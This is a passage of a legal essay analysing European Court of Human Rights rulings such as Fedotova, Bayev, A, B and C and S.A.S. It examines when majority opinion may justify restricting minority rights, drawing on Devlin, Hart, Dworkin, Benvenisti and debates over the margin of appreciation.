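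Eduardo Gill-Pedro replied three days later in *No New Rights in Fedotova*, on the same blog. Three of the seven judges in *Oliari* had written separately that they saw no need for a general positive obligation, and he took this as evidence that the other four had established one. States had promised to secure the Convention rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", and those rights had included private and family life from the beginning. The founders may not have thought of gay couples, but in his view they were wrong to leave them out. He still considered the judgment groundbreaking, because the Court had so clearly rejected Russia's justifications.

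Cranmer was inclined to agree with Gill-Pedro. He also rejected Vikarská's argument that the Court endangered its legitimacy by giving orders that Russia would ignore. He wrote that judges should decide the case before them without fear or favour, and that Russia had already left anyway.

Gill-Pedro is right that the Court had already stated the obligation, and Vikarská is right that it had never imposed it on a state whose parliament, courts and public all opposed it. Their disagreement narrows because the Court had accepted by 2010 that same-sex couples were families who needed recognition, while leaving states a margin over when to introduce new laws. In 2023 it held that Russia could no longer delay. On that reading, the right already existed, although for a government that had never intended to act, the practical effect was the same as that of a new right.

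Under Vikarská's alternative, couples would also have had to sue separately over each tenancy, pension or residence permit. The Court regarded having to go to court for such basic protection as itself a hindrance to private and family life (§ 203). A claim modelled on *Vallianatos*, which challenged the exclusion of same-sex couples from civil unions, would have been difficult in Russia because it had no civil unions.

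The majority did not answer its critics about *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), in which the Grand Chamber had accepted Ireland's restrictions on abortion out of regard for Irish moral views, although most European states were more permissive. Lobov complained of a "deafening silence" about that case. Poppelwell-Scevak, who wanted the Court to go further than it did, cited it to warn campaigners that even a strong consensus may not narrow a state's margin if the judges still see the question as a sensitive moral one.

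## When does majority opinion still count, and how is prejudice told from moral conviction?

In *Fedotova*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the hostility of most Russians could not count against same-sex couples. In other cases it has let majority opinion count. It cited most Italians' support for same-sex couples when it ruled against Italy in 2015. It upheld Ireland's restrictions on abortion in 2010 out of regard for the moral views of the Irish people, and in 2014 it let France ban the full-face veil as a "choice of society". One way to reconcile these rulings is to let a state rely on its people's moral convictions but not on their prejudices. Legal philosophers have argued since 1959 about how to tell the two apart, and the Court's reasoning in *Bayev* suggests some ways to do so.

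### Extending rights and narrowing them

In § 70 of *Bayev*, the Court accepted popular support as a reason for extending the Convention's guarantees but not for narrowing them. This makes sense if the Convention sets a minimum. States may protect people more than it requires, so a majority that wants more protection takes nothing away from anyone's Convention rights. If a majority could also lower the protection, the minimum would depend on each group's popularity and would be lowest for the unpopular groups that need it most.

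The rule is incomplete because the Court did not say when popular sentiment may still support a restriction on moral grounds. It is also hard to apply when the parties disagree about how far a right extends, because one side thinks the right is being narrowed and the other thinks the state is only refusing to extend it.

The couples in *Oliari and Others v. Italy* (2015) wanted a legal status that Italy did not offer. The Italian government denied that it was protecting the traditional family or public morals. It told the European Court of Human Rights that the country needed time for "a gradual maturation of a common view" of this new form of family, and that it could best judge the feelings of its own community (§ 176). The Court checked this claim about public opinion against official surveys, which showed that most Italians accepted same-sex couples and supported their recognition (§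 181). The applicants cited a 2010 study by the research institute Eurispes that found 61.4% support for some form of union (§ 190). Italy's Constitutional Court had also called for legislation in 2010 and in later rulings, while parliament had tried and failed to pass a law for three decades (§§ 180–183).

The surveys weakened Italy's reason for waiting, but they were not the source of the couples' right. In a separate opinion, Judge Paul Mahoney and two colleagues relied on the Constitutional Court's declaration that same-sex couples had a fundamental right to recognition, and on parliament's failure to act on it. They did not list public opinion among the points that decided the case for them.

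When Russia later cited *Oliari* in support of its own surveys, the Grand Chamber replied that Italian opinion had not carried "decisive weight" (*Fedotova*, § 215). The Court had found a violation because Italy had ignored its own highest courts and had no community interest that outweighed the couples' interests. If the surveys had been decisive, the couples' recognition would have depended on the majority's acceptance, a condition the Court had refused to impose since *Barankevich*. But the Grand Chamber played down the Court's 2015 statement that finding no violation would have required it to ignore "the changing conditions in Italy" (*Oliari*, § 186).

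### Irish views on abortion

*A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010) is harder to fit into the rule. Irish law allowed an abortion only when the pregnancy put the woman's life at risk. In 1983, a large majority of voters had approved a constitutional amendment protecting the right to life of the unborn. Three women who had travelled abroad for abortions complained to the Court. One won because Ireland had no procedure she could use to establish whether the risk to her life entitled her to a lawful abortion. The other two, who had wanted abortions for reasons of health or well-being, lost in the Grand Chamber by eleven votes to six.

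The Court accepted that the ban interfered with their private life (§ 216). It also found that a substantial majority of member states allowed abortion on broader grounds (§ 235). Both women could have had an abortion on request in about thirty states, and only three states were stricter than Ireland. But the Court held that this consensus did not decisively narrow Ireland's margin of appreciation (§ 236). It concluded that a ban based on "the profound moral views of the Irish people as to the nature of life" stayed within that margin (§ 241).

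A majority's views therefore helped limit what two women could claim. The Court justified this at § 237 on the ground that European states did not agree on when life begins. It reasoned that if a state may decide whether to protect a foetus as a person, it must have similar latitude in weighing the foetus's interests against the mother's. This distinguishes the Irish case from those against Russia. Irish voters believed that the law protected somebody else's life, and nobody could refute them with evidence, because the disagreement was about who has a right to life. Muscovites who disliked Alekseyev's march could not point to anyone whose rights it threatened.

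But the Court treated evidence of public opinion differently in the Irish and Italian cases. The two women cited opinion polls to show that the Irish had changed their minds since 1983. The Court found these "limited" polls insufficient and relied on referendums (§§ 224–226). Voters had refused in 1992 and 2002 to restrict the grounds for abortion, but nobody had asked them whether to widen them. The Court also considered it important that they had rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008, although a report for the government found that misperceptions about the treaty's effect on abortion law had heavily influenced that vote. In the Italian case five years later, the Court accepted that surveys showed what Italians wanted.

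The best explanation is that the Irish majority had written its view into the constitution, while the Italian majority, as measured by surveys, agreed with the country's highest courts and disagreed only with a parliament that had failed to act. A referendum is firmer evidence than a poll, but it goes out of date. By 2010 nobody in Ireland under 45 had voted in the 1983 referendum, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

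### Draghici on local consensus

Carmen Draghici, a legal scholar at City, University of London, defended the asymmetry in *The Strasbourg Court between European and Local Consensus* (2017), shortly before the Court stated it in *Bayev*. She approved of relying on a "rights-maximising" local consensus, meaning agreement within a single country that lets the Court require more of that state without binding the rest, as in *Oliari*. She rejected reliance on a "rights-minimising" local consensus, which lets a state fall below a standard that most of Europe has accepted, as in *A, B and C*.

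She argued that the Irish ruling departed from the Court's earlier practice. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), Britain had argued without success that judicial corporal punishment on the Isle of Man did not outrage public opinion there. She compared Ireland to a "persistent objector", a state that is exempt from a rule of customary international law because it opposed the rule from the start. International lawyers rarely accept this excuse, and she thought it was even less acceptable under a human rights treaty with its own court. She also argued that the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion undermined the case for an absolute ban, which in practice protected prenatal life only when the woman was too poor to travel. The Court conceded that the ban might be largely ineffective (§ 239). Six judges dissented on this part of the case and strongly disagreed that the option of travelling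 could justify the ban (joint opinion, reproduced by Lexploria).

Draghici expected critics to accuse her of a double standard. She replied that once general practice in Europe has settled what a right requires, a national majority's preference alone cannot justify weaker protection. Where Europe has not yet agreed, reform can begin in the countries whose people support it. She admitted that the Court is not well placed to measure public opinion and should normally presume that a parliament speaks for its people. In her view, a ruling by the country's own constitutional court can rebut that presumption.

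Her answer defends the asymmetry only where most states already agree, and whether it is fair to rely on their agreement is a separate dispute. While Europe is divided, it also has an awkward result, because if the Court looks to local support, same-sex couples win recognition first in the countries where they are already popular. Draghici accepted this as a temporary compromise that was better than no progress. Under the principle from *Barankevich*, a minority's popularity would not affect its rights even temporarily.

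### The face veil and "living together"

From 11 April 2011, French law prohibited people from concealing their faces in public places. The applicant in *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), whom the Court's press release describes as a devout Muslim, wore the burqa and niqab. The Grand Chamber found that the ban did not violate her rights to private life and freedom of religion.

The Court rejected two of France's several justifications. It held that a state could not invoke equality between the sexes to ban a practice that women such as the applicant defended, and that human dignity could not justify a blanket ban. According to the case summary on Lexploria, the judges thought many people might find the veil strange, but it expressed a cultural identity and so contributed to pluralism.

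The Court accepted the third justification, which France called respect for "living together". It treated this as part of protecting the rights of others, specifically their right to live "in a space of socialisation which makes living together easier" (§ 122). It then described the ban as a "choice of society" that had emerged from a democratic process, and gave France a wide margin of appreciation (§§ 153–154). Yeginsu and Elliott, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, concluded that proportionality depended on this choice and on the light penalty, a fine of at most €150.

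Eva Brems, a professor of human rights law at Ghent University, objected on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2014) that the ban rested on the unease of a large majority, and that everything pointed to prejudice against Muslims as its source. She cited research finding that women who wore the veil had not avoided contact with others, but many members of the public had not wanted to deal with them. The Court, she argued, had therefore protected people's right to socialise by removing from the streets the women they refused to socialise with. Three years before *Bayev*, she asked how the Court would distinguish this ban from Russia's ban on "homosexual propaganda", except that gay people were relatively popular in Europe and conservative Muslims were not.

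The Court gave some weight to the fact that the French law did not mention religion (§ 151). Brems called this extreme formalism, because the parliamentary inquiry and debates showed that Islam was the reason for the ban. The Court had looked past officials' stated reasons in *Bączkowski* and *Alekseyev*, but in *S.A.S.* it noticed the hostility and did not act on it. A report by the *Cambridge International Law Journal* (CILJ) records the judges' concern about Islamophobic remarks in the debate and about the risk that the law would reinforce stereotypes. In *Bayev*, by contrast, the Court held it against Russia "above all" that its laws reinforced stigma (§ 83).

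Draghici thought deference was appropriate in *S.A.S.* because the ban came out of extensive public debate. But the European Court ruled against Russia's propaganda law even though parliament and the Constitutional Court had backed it. European consensus distinguishes the two cases better. The European Court found a consensus in *Bayev*, whereas in *S.A.S.* it noted that the veil was not an issue in some states. Judges Nussberger and Jäderblom, who dissented, thought that 45 of the 47 member states had shown agreement by not legislating. Draghici replied that a country's inaction on a problem it does not have is not evidence of consensus.

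Even if she is right, the difference affects how much latitude France had and does not make the majority's discomfort a better reason for a ban. *S.A.S.* therefore seems to contradict the later rule in *Bayev*. The Court avoided an open conflict by describing the discomfort as a right of the people who felt it.

### What makes a view a moral one?

In *A, B and C* the Court called the Irish majority's views profound moral values, and in *Bayev* it found that the Russian law embodied a predisposed bias. It defined neither term. The best-known attempt to distinguish moral conviction from prejudice came out of a debate about the same criminal laws that Jeffrey Dudgeon later challenged.

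In 1957 a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing gay sex between consenting adults in private, because some private morality was "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked that principle in his 1959 lecture *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, so a society may use the law to protect them just as it uses the law against subversion. Lawmakers could identify this morality by asking what an ordinary, reasonable person, such as a juror, would think. In his view this person need not give reasons, since the judgement might be largely a matter of feeling. Devlin thought society should tolerate as much individual freedom as its integrity allowed, and that mere dislike of a practice was not enough to punish it. But he took deeply felt disgust as a good indication that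 a practice had reached the limits of toleration. By that test, Russia's surveys would have been strong evidence for its laws.

H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied in a radio talk that year and then in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty, but argued that this did not mean a society would fall apart whenever its views on sex changed. He found no more evidence for that than for the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He also argued that if the law protected people from the distress of merely knowing that others are doing something they think wrong, the only freedom left would be to do things nobody seriously objected to. The Court took a similar view of such distress in *Dudgeon*.

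Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, accepted more of Devlin's argument than Hart did. In "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals", published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1966, he granted that a community's morality might count, but he thought Devlin was wrong about what a moral position is. Someone who holds one must be able to give some reason for it, and certain reasons do not qualify:

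- **Prejudice.** A person who calls gay men inferior because they are not "real men" is condemning them for what they are. Our own conventions of moral argument do not usually let us blame people for characteristics they cannot help.
- **Mere aversion.** "They make me sick" reports a feeling. A moral position should justify the feeling, and the feeling cannot justify the position.
- **False factual claims.** A view that depends on the claim that gay sex is physically debilitating fails if the claim is false and the speaker ignores the ordinary standards of evidence.
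- **Parroting.** Someone who says only that everyone knows homosexuality is a sin is repeating other people's view and has none of his own.

Dworkin also required anyone who gives a reason to accept the general principle behind it and apply it consistently in other cases. A legislator who hears that the public condemns something should therefore test whether that consensus rests on moral conviction or prejudice before acting on it. He cannot question every citizen, but he can examine the arguments people make in public.

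In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin added a distinction between preferences that does not depend on why people hold them. A personal preference is about what someone wants for himself, and an external preference is about what goods and opportunities others should get. His example was Heman Sweatt, whom the University of Texas law school rejected in 1946 because he was black. If officials add up everybody's preferences, including the wish of many white people that black people should have less, Sweatt's chances depend on how much respect others have for him. Dworkin thought rights should protect people from such decisions.

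A majority can, however, present an external preference as a personal one. Dworkin's example is a white student who prefers white classmates. The student wants something for himself, but usually because he holds black people in contempt, so Dworkin treated the preference as parasitic on an external one. The same analysis fits the soldiers in *Smith and Grady* who did not want to serve with gay colleagues. It probably also fits much of the French public's wish for a space of socialisation without veiled women, although some people may simply find it hard to talk to someone whose face they cannot see.

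Dworkin's distinction does not match the Court's asymmetry. Heterosexual Italians' support for recognising same-sex couples was also an external preference, so an official following Dworkin would ignore it along with Russian hostility. This is another reason to read the surveys in *Oliari* as a rebuttal of the government's excuse and not as votes for the couples. Hart also criticised the distinction in a 1979 essay. Dworkin had argued that counting external preferences meant counting some people twice. Hart answered that it counted each preference once, and that excluding external preferences would leave out some of what people wanted.

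### The signs in the Court's own reasoning

In *Bayev*, the Court relied on several points that resemble Dworkin's tests, although it did not present them as a general method. The law stated that same-sex relationships were inferior (§ 90), the government had no evidence of harm to children (§ 78), and Russia had no equivalent rule for the heterosexual majority. The government said that it also restricted information about heterosexual relations (§ 48), but those restrictions concerned sexual content. The activists pointed out that the propaganda ban also covered love and family ties between people of the same sex, while "traditional" couples faced no such limit (§ 54).

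All three signs point to prejudice in the law and its justification, though not necessarily in every Russian who supported it. The Family and Demography Foundation told the Court that all major religions considered homosexual behaviour immoral (§ 58). A believer who disapproves of all sex outside marriage, and applies the same standard to himself and his heterosexual neighbours, may well hold a moral position in Dworkin's sense. But his conviction would not explain a law that punished people for calling gay relationships normal and not for promoting heterosexual affairs.

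The Irish ban on abortion gives a less clear result. The constitution acknowledged the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother", so it did not describe women as inferior. The Court also insisted that a woman's right to private life was not "of a lesser stature" (§ 238). Evidence could not settle whether a foetus is a person, so the lack of proof does not count against Irish voters as it did against Russia's claims about children. But it was doubtful that the ban saved any lives, which is a question evidence could answer. According to British figures cited by two interveners, 4,686 women who gave Irish addresses had abortions in England and Wales in 2007 (§ 206).

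Looking for a matching rule does not work well here, because men cannot become pregnant. Dworkin's demand for consistency is more useful. In 1992 Irish voters accepted that women could travel abroad for abortions that were a crime at home, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a foetus has the same right to life as its mother. But people with sincere convictions also make compromises, and many Irish voters may have been unwilling to stop women at the border. On balance, the ban seems to have rested on moral conviction. That does not prove it was proportionate, and the six dissenters could have accepted the conviction as genuine and still found a violation.

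These signs make prejudice easier to detect in crude laws than in careful ones. France's ban applied to anyone who covered their face, with exceptions for purposes such as health, sport and festivities, so it declared nobody inferior and on paper treated everyone alike. Judges could have exposed it only by demanding evidence of harm, and in *S.A.S.* the Court did not press for that evidence. Russia's parliament could have drafted a similarly neutral law by banning all discussion of relationships near schools and leaving the police to decide whom to fine. To find prejudice in such a law, judges have to look at the debates that produced it and at how officials apply it.

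### Is "prejudice" just a label?

Judge Dedov complained in *Bayev* that the Court had treated a conflict between rights as a case of discrimination. A broader version of his complaint is that judges label a view a moral conviction or a prejudice according to whether they respect it. The European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian group that intervened in *Oliari*, argued that if the Court updated rights according to changing morals, the protection of those rights would depend on which judges happened to be sitting (§ 152). The Centre cited an Austrian adoption case that the Grand Chamber had decided by ten votes to seven. Brems came close to the same charge from the opposite side when she suggested that the Court protected the minorities Europeans liked.

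History gives the objection some support. In 1955 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected a West German man's complaint about the punishment of gay sex because it held that a state could punish it to protect health and morals. The Convention's text on private life has not changed since. Dworkin's account has a related weakness, because he took the rules about which reasons count from his own community's conventions of argument. In a society where most people regard homosexuality as a choice, few of those people will accept that they should not blame others for it.

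The objection is weaker because the Court did not rely only on the label of prejudice. In *Fedotova* it also held that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance, a principle that applies whether the majority is bigoted or devout. In *Dudgeon* it ruled for the applicant while accepting that his opponents were sincere. A judge can also ask a government for evidence of harm, or ask why its rule does not apply to the majority, without disagreeing with its morals. Governments can prepare for both questions, and one with good answers can win even before judges who dislike its policy. The charge of favouritism is most convincing in *S.A.S.*, where the Court accepted that the majority had a right to easier social contact but did not require France to show that veiled women had made such contact harder.

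## Does deference to states endanger minorities, as Benvenisti argued?

In *S.A.S.*, women who wore the face veil lost largely because the European Court of Human Rights gave France a wide margin of appreciation. Fifteen years earlier, in *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards* (1999), the Israeli international law scholar Eyal Benvenisti had argued that when the Court defers to a state, it leaves minorities to the majorities they need protection from. He did not think looking for a European consensus solved this, because it replaces the majority in one country with a majority of countries.

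In all three cases against Russia, the Court refused to defer and gay people won, which seems to count against Benvenisti's argument. But each time the Court also cited agreement among European states. Other cases suggest that Alekseyev would have won without that agreement and that the couples in *Fedotova* probably would not have.

### Benvenisti's objections

Benvenisti objected on principle to letting national practice settle what a human right requires. He called the margin of appreciation a "principled recognition of moral relativism", at odds with the universality of human rights, and wrote that by relying on consensus the Court "relinquishes its duty to set universal standards" (both quoted in Tripkovic 2021, *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus*).

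He also had a more practical objection to do with who makes the national decision. Benvenisti accepted that some deference might suit policies that affect everyone in a country more or less alike. *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), about night flights at Heathrow, involved a policy close to this type. Tripkovic explains that the Court deferred to Britain partly because experts had examined the question properly and partly because states have some freedom to decide how to develop their economies. People who live under a flight path may lose such a dispute, but they are not a despised group and can find allies for the next one.

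The Court defers to national authorities because they know their country better than an international judge does. But when most people want to restrict the rights of a minority that regularly loses in politics, a parliament that answers to those people is close to being a judge in its own case. Benvenisti concluded that the Court should not defer in such conflicts, and that correcting this weakness of democracy is one of the Court's most important tasks.

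Benvenisti thought that relying on consensus repeated the problem at European level. The Court finds a consensus mainly by comparing national laws, and in every state those laws come from a majority. If a group is unpopular across Europe, few laws will protect it, and the Court will find little agreement in its favour. *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001) fits this description. Sally Chapman, a Gypsy, wanted to live in a caravan on land she owned, but the local authority refused planning permission. The Grand Chamber saw an emerging agreement that minorities had special needs, but found it too vague to guide a decision, and she lost by ten votes to seven. The dissenters, as McGoldrick recounts, thought the consensus was concrete enough.

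Consensus among states can do more for a group that is unpopular in only some of them. Same-sex couples had little hope of persuading the Russian parliament, but by 2023 thirty other states legally recognised them, and the Court took that into account in its judgment on Russia.

### Carolene Products and Ely

The US Supreme Court had faced the same difficulty in 1938 in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.*, when it upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, between states. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that courts should presume ordinary economic laws to be constitutional if they have some rational basis. In the fourth footnote of his opinion, he suggested that this presumption might be weaker for laws that seem to breach a specific prohibition in the Constitution, laws that restrict the political processes through which people normally get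 bad laws repealed, and laws aimed at religious, national or racial minorities. He wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might keep the political process from protecting them as it ordinarily would.

John Hart Ely, a law professor at Harvard, developed the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should overrule legislators to keep the political process fair, not merely because the judges have better values. They should intervene when people in power block the channels of political change, or when a majority's representatives systematically disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice. In ordinary politics, a small group protects itself by trading votes with others. Prejudice prevents this, because others refuse to deal with the group even when they would benefit.

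Both of Ely's grounds for intervening apply to *Alekseyev* and *Bayev*, because Russian authorities stopped a minority from campaigning and did so because they disapproved of that minority. In *Fedotova*, only the second ground fits the couples' complaint, since they were asking for a legal status and not for a chance to argue for one. An American judge who followed Ely might therefore have found *Fedotova* harder, as the European Court did.

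In "Beyond Carolene Products" (1985), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman argued that Stone had described the wrong minorities. People who are easy to identify and live close together can organise and elect their own representatives. A group whose members are scattered and can hide is often weaker. Ackerman gave gay people as an example, since each of them can avoid abuse by keeping quiet, which leaves few to speak for the rest. Ely had already noticed that hostility keeps gay people in hiding, so others do not get to know them and the hostility persists. Russia's propaganda law made this worse by fining those who came forward.

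Ely also saw that hostility alone cannot be the test, because burglars are unpopular too and legislators have good reason to act against them. Benvenisti's rule has the same limit, because a court must decide that a group keeps losing because of prejudice before it refuses to defer. To decide that, it needs some version of the tests for prejudice that Dworkin proposed and the Court applied in *Bayev*.

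### Deference with conditions

Andreas Follesdal, a political philosopher at the University of Oslo, defends the margin in *In defense of deference* (2021) but accepts much of Benvenisti's practical objection. He thinks the Court should defer to national authorities only when they are at least as likely as the Court to recognise a violation. For that, a country needs a working democracy and independent courts that are unlikely to favour the state. Its authorities must also have tested in good faith whether the measure was proportionate, by considering its effects on everyone and looking for less restrictive alternatives.

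Benvenisti would allow states no margin of appreciation over rights that democracy depends on, such as freedom of political debate. He values democratic decisions partly because an opposition has reasons to find fault with the government's policies, so a state that silences its critics loses its claim to deference. He also thinks majority rule does not reliably protect certain vital interests of vulnerable minorities. He writes that public debate can make people fairer to a minority but can also strengthen their prejudices.

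Russia met few of these conditions. *Alekseyev* and *Bayev* concerned political expression by an unpopular minority, and Moscow's mayor had announced the first ban before he knew the marchers' plans. In *Fedotova* the national courts treated the definition of marriage as decisive and did not weigh what the couples lost by having no legal recognition.

The proportionality condition is easier to satisfy formally. Russia's Constitutional Court considered both free speech and children's interests in 2014 and still upheld the propaganda law. France held a parliamentary inquiry before it banned the face veil. If the European Court checked only whether national institutions had weighed the right considerations, a careful government could learn to produce documents showing that they had. Follesdal's answer has to depend on the words "in good faith", and the Court cannot judge good faith without examining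 the reasons.

McGoldrick defends the margin partly on democratic grounds, but concedes that European democracies have seriously abused the rights of minorities such as the Roma. He lists Benvenisti among the doctrine's critics and answers that the Court is alert to the fair treatment of minorities. He cites *Leyla Şahin v. Turkey* (2005), which is an awkward example because the Grand Chamber repeated its usual words about majorities and minorities and then upheld a Turkish university's ban on Islamic headscarves. By McGoldrick's own account, almost all European states agreed that adult women could wear religious clothing at university. The Court found no consensus because it asked a broader question about the place of religion in society and education.

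*Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010) is better evidence for McGoldrick's answer. Hungary had taken away Kiss's right to vote because he was under partial guardianship for a mental illness. States usually have a wide margin over voting rules, but the Court reviewed this one strictly because it applied to people with a history of suffering prejudice and treated them all alike. The Court also found no evidence that the Hungarian parliament had ever weighed the competing interests. Kiss won because the Court did roughly what Benvenisti had recommended.

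The Court's doctrine therefore already applies most of Benvenisti's rule to groups that the Court recognises as victims of past discrimination, including gay people. The danger he described remains for other groups. In *S.A.S.*, the Court noted the Islamophobic remarks in the French debate but still deferred to France.

### Other states' laws as evidence

Shai Dothan, a scholar of international courts, defends consensus as a way to find good policies, using the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of states, n, each choose between two policies, one of which is better, and each state independently has the same probability, p, of choosing the better one. The probability that a majority chooses the better policy is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k states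 out of n. If 47 states each have a 60% chance of being right, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. On these assumptions, a court that follows the majority is more likely to choose the better policy than one that defers to the single state before it.

The same formula shows why Benvenisti might worry. If prejudice reduces each state's chance of being right to 40%, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time, and adding more states will lower that figure further.

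Dothan answers that states may all be unfair to minorities, but not necessarily in the same way. If one third of them deny minorities a fair trial, another third restrict their speech and the rest invade their privacy, then two thirds of states still respect each of these rights, and the Court can require every state to respect all three. He accepts that consensus will fail where most of Europe shares a bias against the same group. Even then, he thinks deferring to one state is no better and the Court may have to rely on moral principle, although judges disagree about moral principles and states may see such a ruling as arbitrary.

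This works less well for gay people than for his imaginary minorities. Hostility to them had similar sources in many countries, including religious teaching and old criminal laws, so the states' errors were unlikely to offset one another. Follesdal similarly objects that states copy each other's laws and therefore do not decide independently. He adds that the theorem assumes one correct answer, whereas the Convention lets states choose among many acceptable laws.

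Dothan thinks the margin of appreciation can reduce the copying. If the Court tells states where the consensus lies but gives them time before it finds a violation, they have less reason to guess what the majority will do and join it in advance. He illustrates this with Britain's refusal to change the sex recorded on transgender people's birth certificates. The Court ruled for Britain in 1986, 1990 and 1998 while warning it to keep the law under review, then ruled against it in 2002. The delay may have benefited states, but it left the people who lost the first three cases unable to correct their birth certificates in the meantime.

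Follesdal gives consensus a smaller role that avoids most of these problems. When several states start to protect a group, the Court can look at their reasons and may discover a form of discrimination it had missed. A few states with very good reasons might be enough, and they could include countries outside Europe, such as Canada or South Africa. Follesdal rejects making consensus a necessary condition for protection, citing Benvenisti's point that requiring it would leave the Court too exposed to biased majorities.

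Boštjan Zupančič, a former judge of the Court, objected to counting at all. In a comparison Branda quotes in *Minority Rights between the European Consensus*, he described a panel of doctors who disagree about whether a patient has cancer. What matters is whether she has it, not how many of them think so. The comparison is fair against anyone who treats a majority as proof, but less fair to Dothan, who treats it as evidence. If the doctors had examined the patient separately, it would be sensible for her to give some weight to a large majority.

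### Do rights depend on practice?

Tripkovic argues that human rights ultimately depend on social practices, and that democracy, sovereignty and respect for cultural differences help to determine what those rights require. On this account, the Court does not abandon human rights when it considers what states do. He rejects the assumption behind Benvenisti's charge of relativism, which he calls foundationalism. It holds that human rights come from valuable features all people share, such as the capacity to direct their own lives, and exist whether or not any society recognises them. On that view, relying on consensus looks like a mistake, because the number of states with a particular law cannot change what people are owed.

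Tripkovic separates the people who judge from the people they judge, so his view does not help Russia, whose practice was hostile to gay people. Under our practice of human rights, we condemn torture everywhere, including in cultures that accept it. In the same way, European states can apply their shared practice to condemn a Russian law that most Russians support, because on his account a right need not be popular in the country where someone claims it.

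The account has more trouble when the shared practice is prejudiced. In 1955 the European Commission of Human Rights let West Germany punish gay sex. Tripkovic can reply that a practice contains general commitments as well as particular rules, and that judges can use the commitments to criticise the rules. A lawyer in 1955 could have argued that such laws contradicted the states' own promise to respect private life, but the Commission did not accept that argument.

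Tripkovic also gives three practical reasons for thinking that the Court's doctrines need not hurt minorities. When the Court uses consensus to develop the Convention, the result favours minorities in the vast majority of cases. If it finds no consensus, it can still protect a group, and it sometimes asks for less agreement because states have committed themselves to protecting minorities. And before it gives a state a wide margin, it looks for an inclusive and reflective national debate and not just a majority vote. Tripkovic nevertheless accepts that the Court arguably failed minorities in *A, B and C* and *S.A.S.*

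His first reason is weaker than it seems. Branda quotes Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou, who has written a book on European consensus, as observing that the Court usually invokes consensus when a state's law departs from it. So in many of the cases where the Court discusses consensus, one state was behind the rest and the applicant had a good chance of winning. We can learn much less from these cases about minorities that nearly every state treats badly.

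Tripkovic still has good reason to be modest about judges. A court that claimed to know directly what humanity requires could also be wrong, and minorities would have little protection if its judges shared the majority's prejudice. But Benvenisti's practical objection does not depend on that claim. Someone can agree that rights come from social practice and still deny that a majority alone should decide how far to respect a group it dislikes.

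### A committee that rejects the margin

The UN Human Rights Committee reviews similar rights without the margin of appreciation, so it offers a partial test of what happens when an international body does so. The Committee did once use something similar. In *Hertzberg and Others v. Finland* (1982), Finland's public broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality, at a time when the criminal code punished encouraging it. The Committee found no violation, reasoning that public morals differed widely and that national authorities needed "a certain margin of discretion".

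The Committee later changed its approach. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), it refused to treat morals as a purely domestic matter and ruled against Tasmania's ban on gay sex. In General Comment No. 34 (2011), its guidance on freedom of expression, it said that the scope of this freedom did not depend on a margin of appreciation and that the Committee itself would decide whether a restriction was necessary (§ 36). A state that restricts speech to protect morals must also rely on principles from more than one tradition (§ 32). Russia's appeal to the beliefs of its major religions would have been hard to reconcile with that rule.

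McGoldrick regrets the Committee's rejection of the margin and calls it one of the "great intellectual mysteries" of the field. He argues that every main reason for the margin applies equally to the Committee, which also supervises democracies from a distance and knows less about them than their own institutions do. A partial explanation may be that the Committee's views on individual complaints are not legally binding in the way the Court's judgments are, so the Committee overrides national democracy less when it disagrees with a government.

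The Committee rejects the margin but has not accepted every claim. In *Joslin and Others v. New Zealand* (2002), two lesbian couples complained that they could not marry. The Committee ruled against them because the treaty gives the right to marry to "men and women", the same wording on which Schalk and Kopf lost in Strasbourg. A year later, in *Young v. Australia*, it found discrimination where Australia had denied a pension to a veteran's surviving male partner but would have paid it to an unmarried partner of the opposite sex. Even without a margin, judges have to decide what the text requires, and a minority can lose on that question.

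### The Russian cases without a consensus

The Committee's decisions help show how much consensus mattered in the first two Russian cases. Fedotova took her fine for the Ryazan posters to the Committee, while Bayev took his, for the same slogans, to the Court. The Committee found a violation without needing agreement among European states. It also ruled for Alekseyev after Moscow refused, because of possible disorder, to let him picket outside the Iranian embassy. A body that gives governments no margin can therefore reach the same results as the Strasbourg Court by finding that there was no convincing reason for the restriction.

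The Court would probably have decided *Alekseyev* the same way without a European consensus. It cited the consensus when it refused Russia a wide margin on morals, but on disorder it followed *Barankevich*, where it had protected an unpopular congregation without surveying other states' laws. The government had no risk assessment, and the link between the mayor's disapproval and the bans was plain. The Court also held at § 84 that the lack of agreement on same-sex marriage was irrelevant to the right to campaign.

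It is less certain that *Bayev* would have come out the same way without a European consensus. At § 66 the Court relied on the clear consensus to reject the usual reason for a wide margin on moral questions. Three years earlier, in *S.A.S.*, it had found no consensus and accepted a ban that a democratic parliament had passed after a long debate. If European states had been divided over speech about homosexuality, Russia could have asked for the same deference. The law's wording about social equivalence and the lack of evidence of harm should still have been enough for the Court to rule against Russia. But *S.A.S.* shows that the Court does not always look closely at a law even when there is evidence of hostility.

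The Court relied much more on agreement among states in *Fedotova*, and the best evidence is that Schalk and Kopf lost their case in 2010. The Court accepted then that same-sex couples needed legal recognition, but it ruled against the two men partly because most European states did not yet provide it (§ 105). By 2023 most of them did, and the Court found that states had a duty to provide it, although the couples' needs had not changed.

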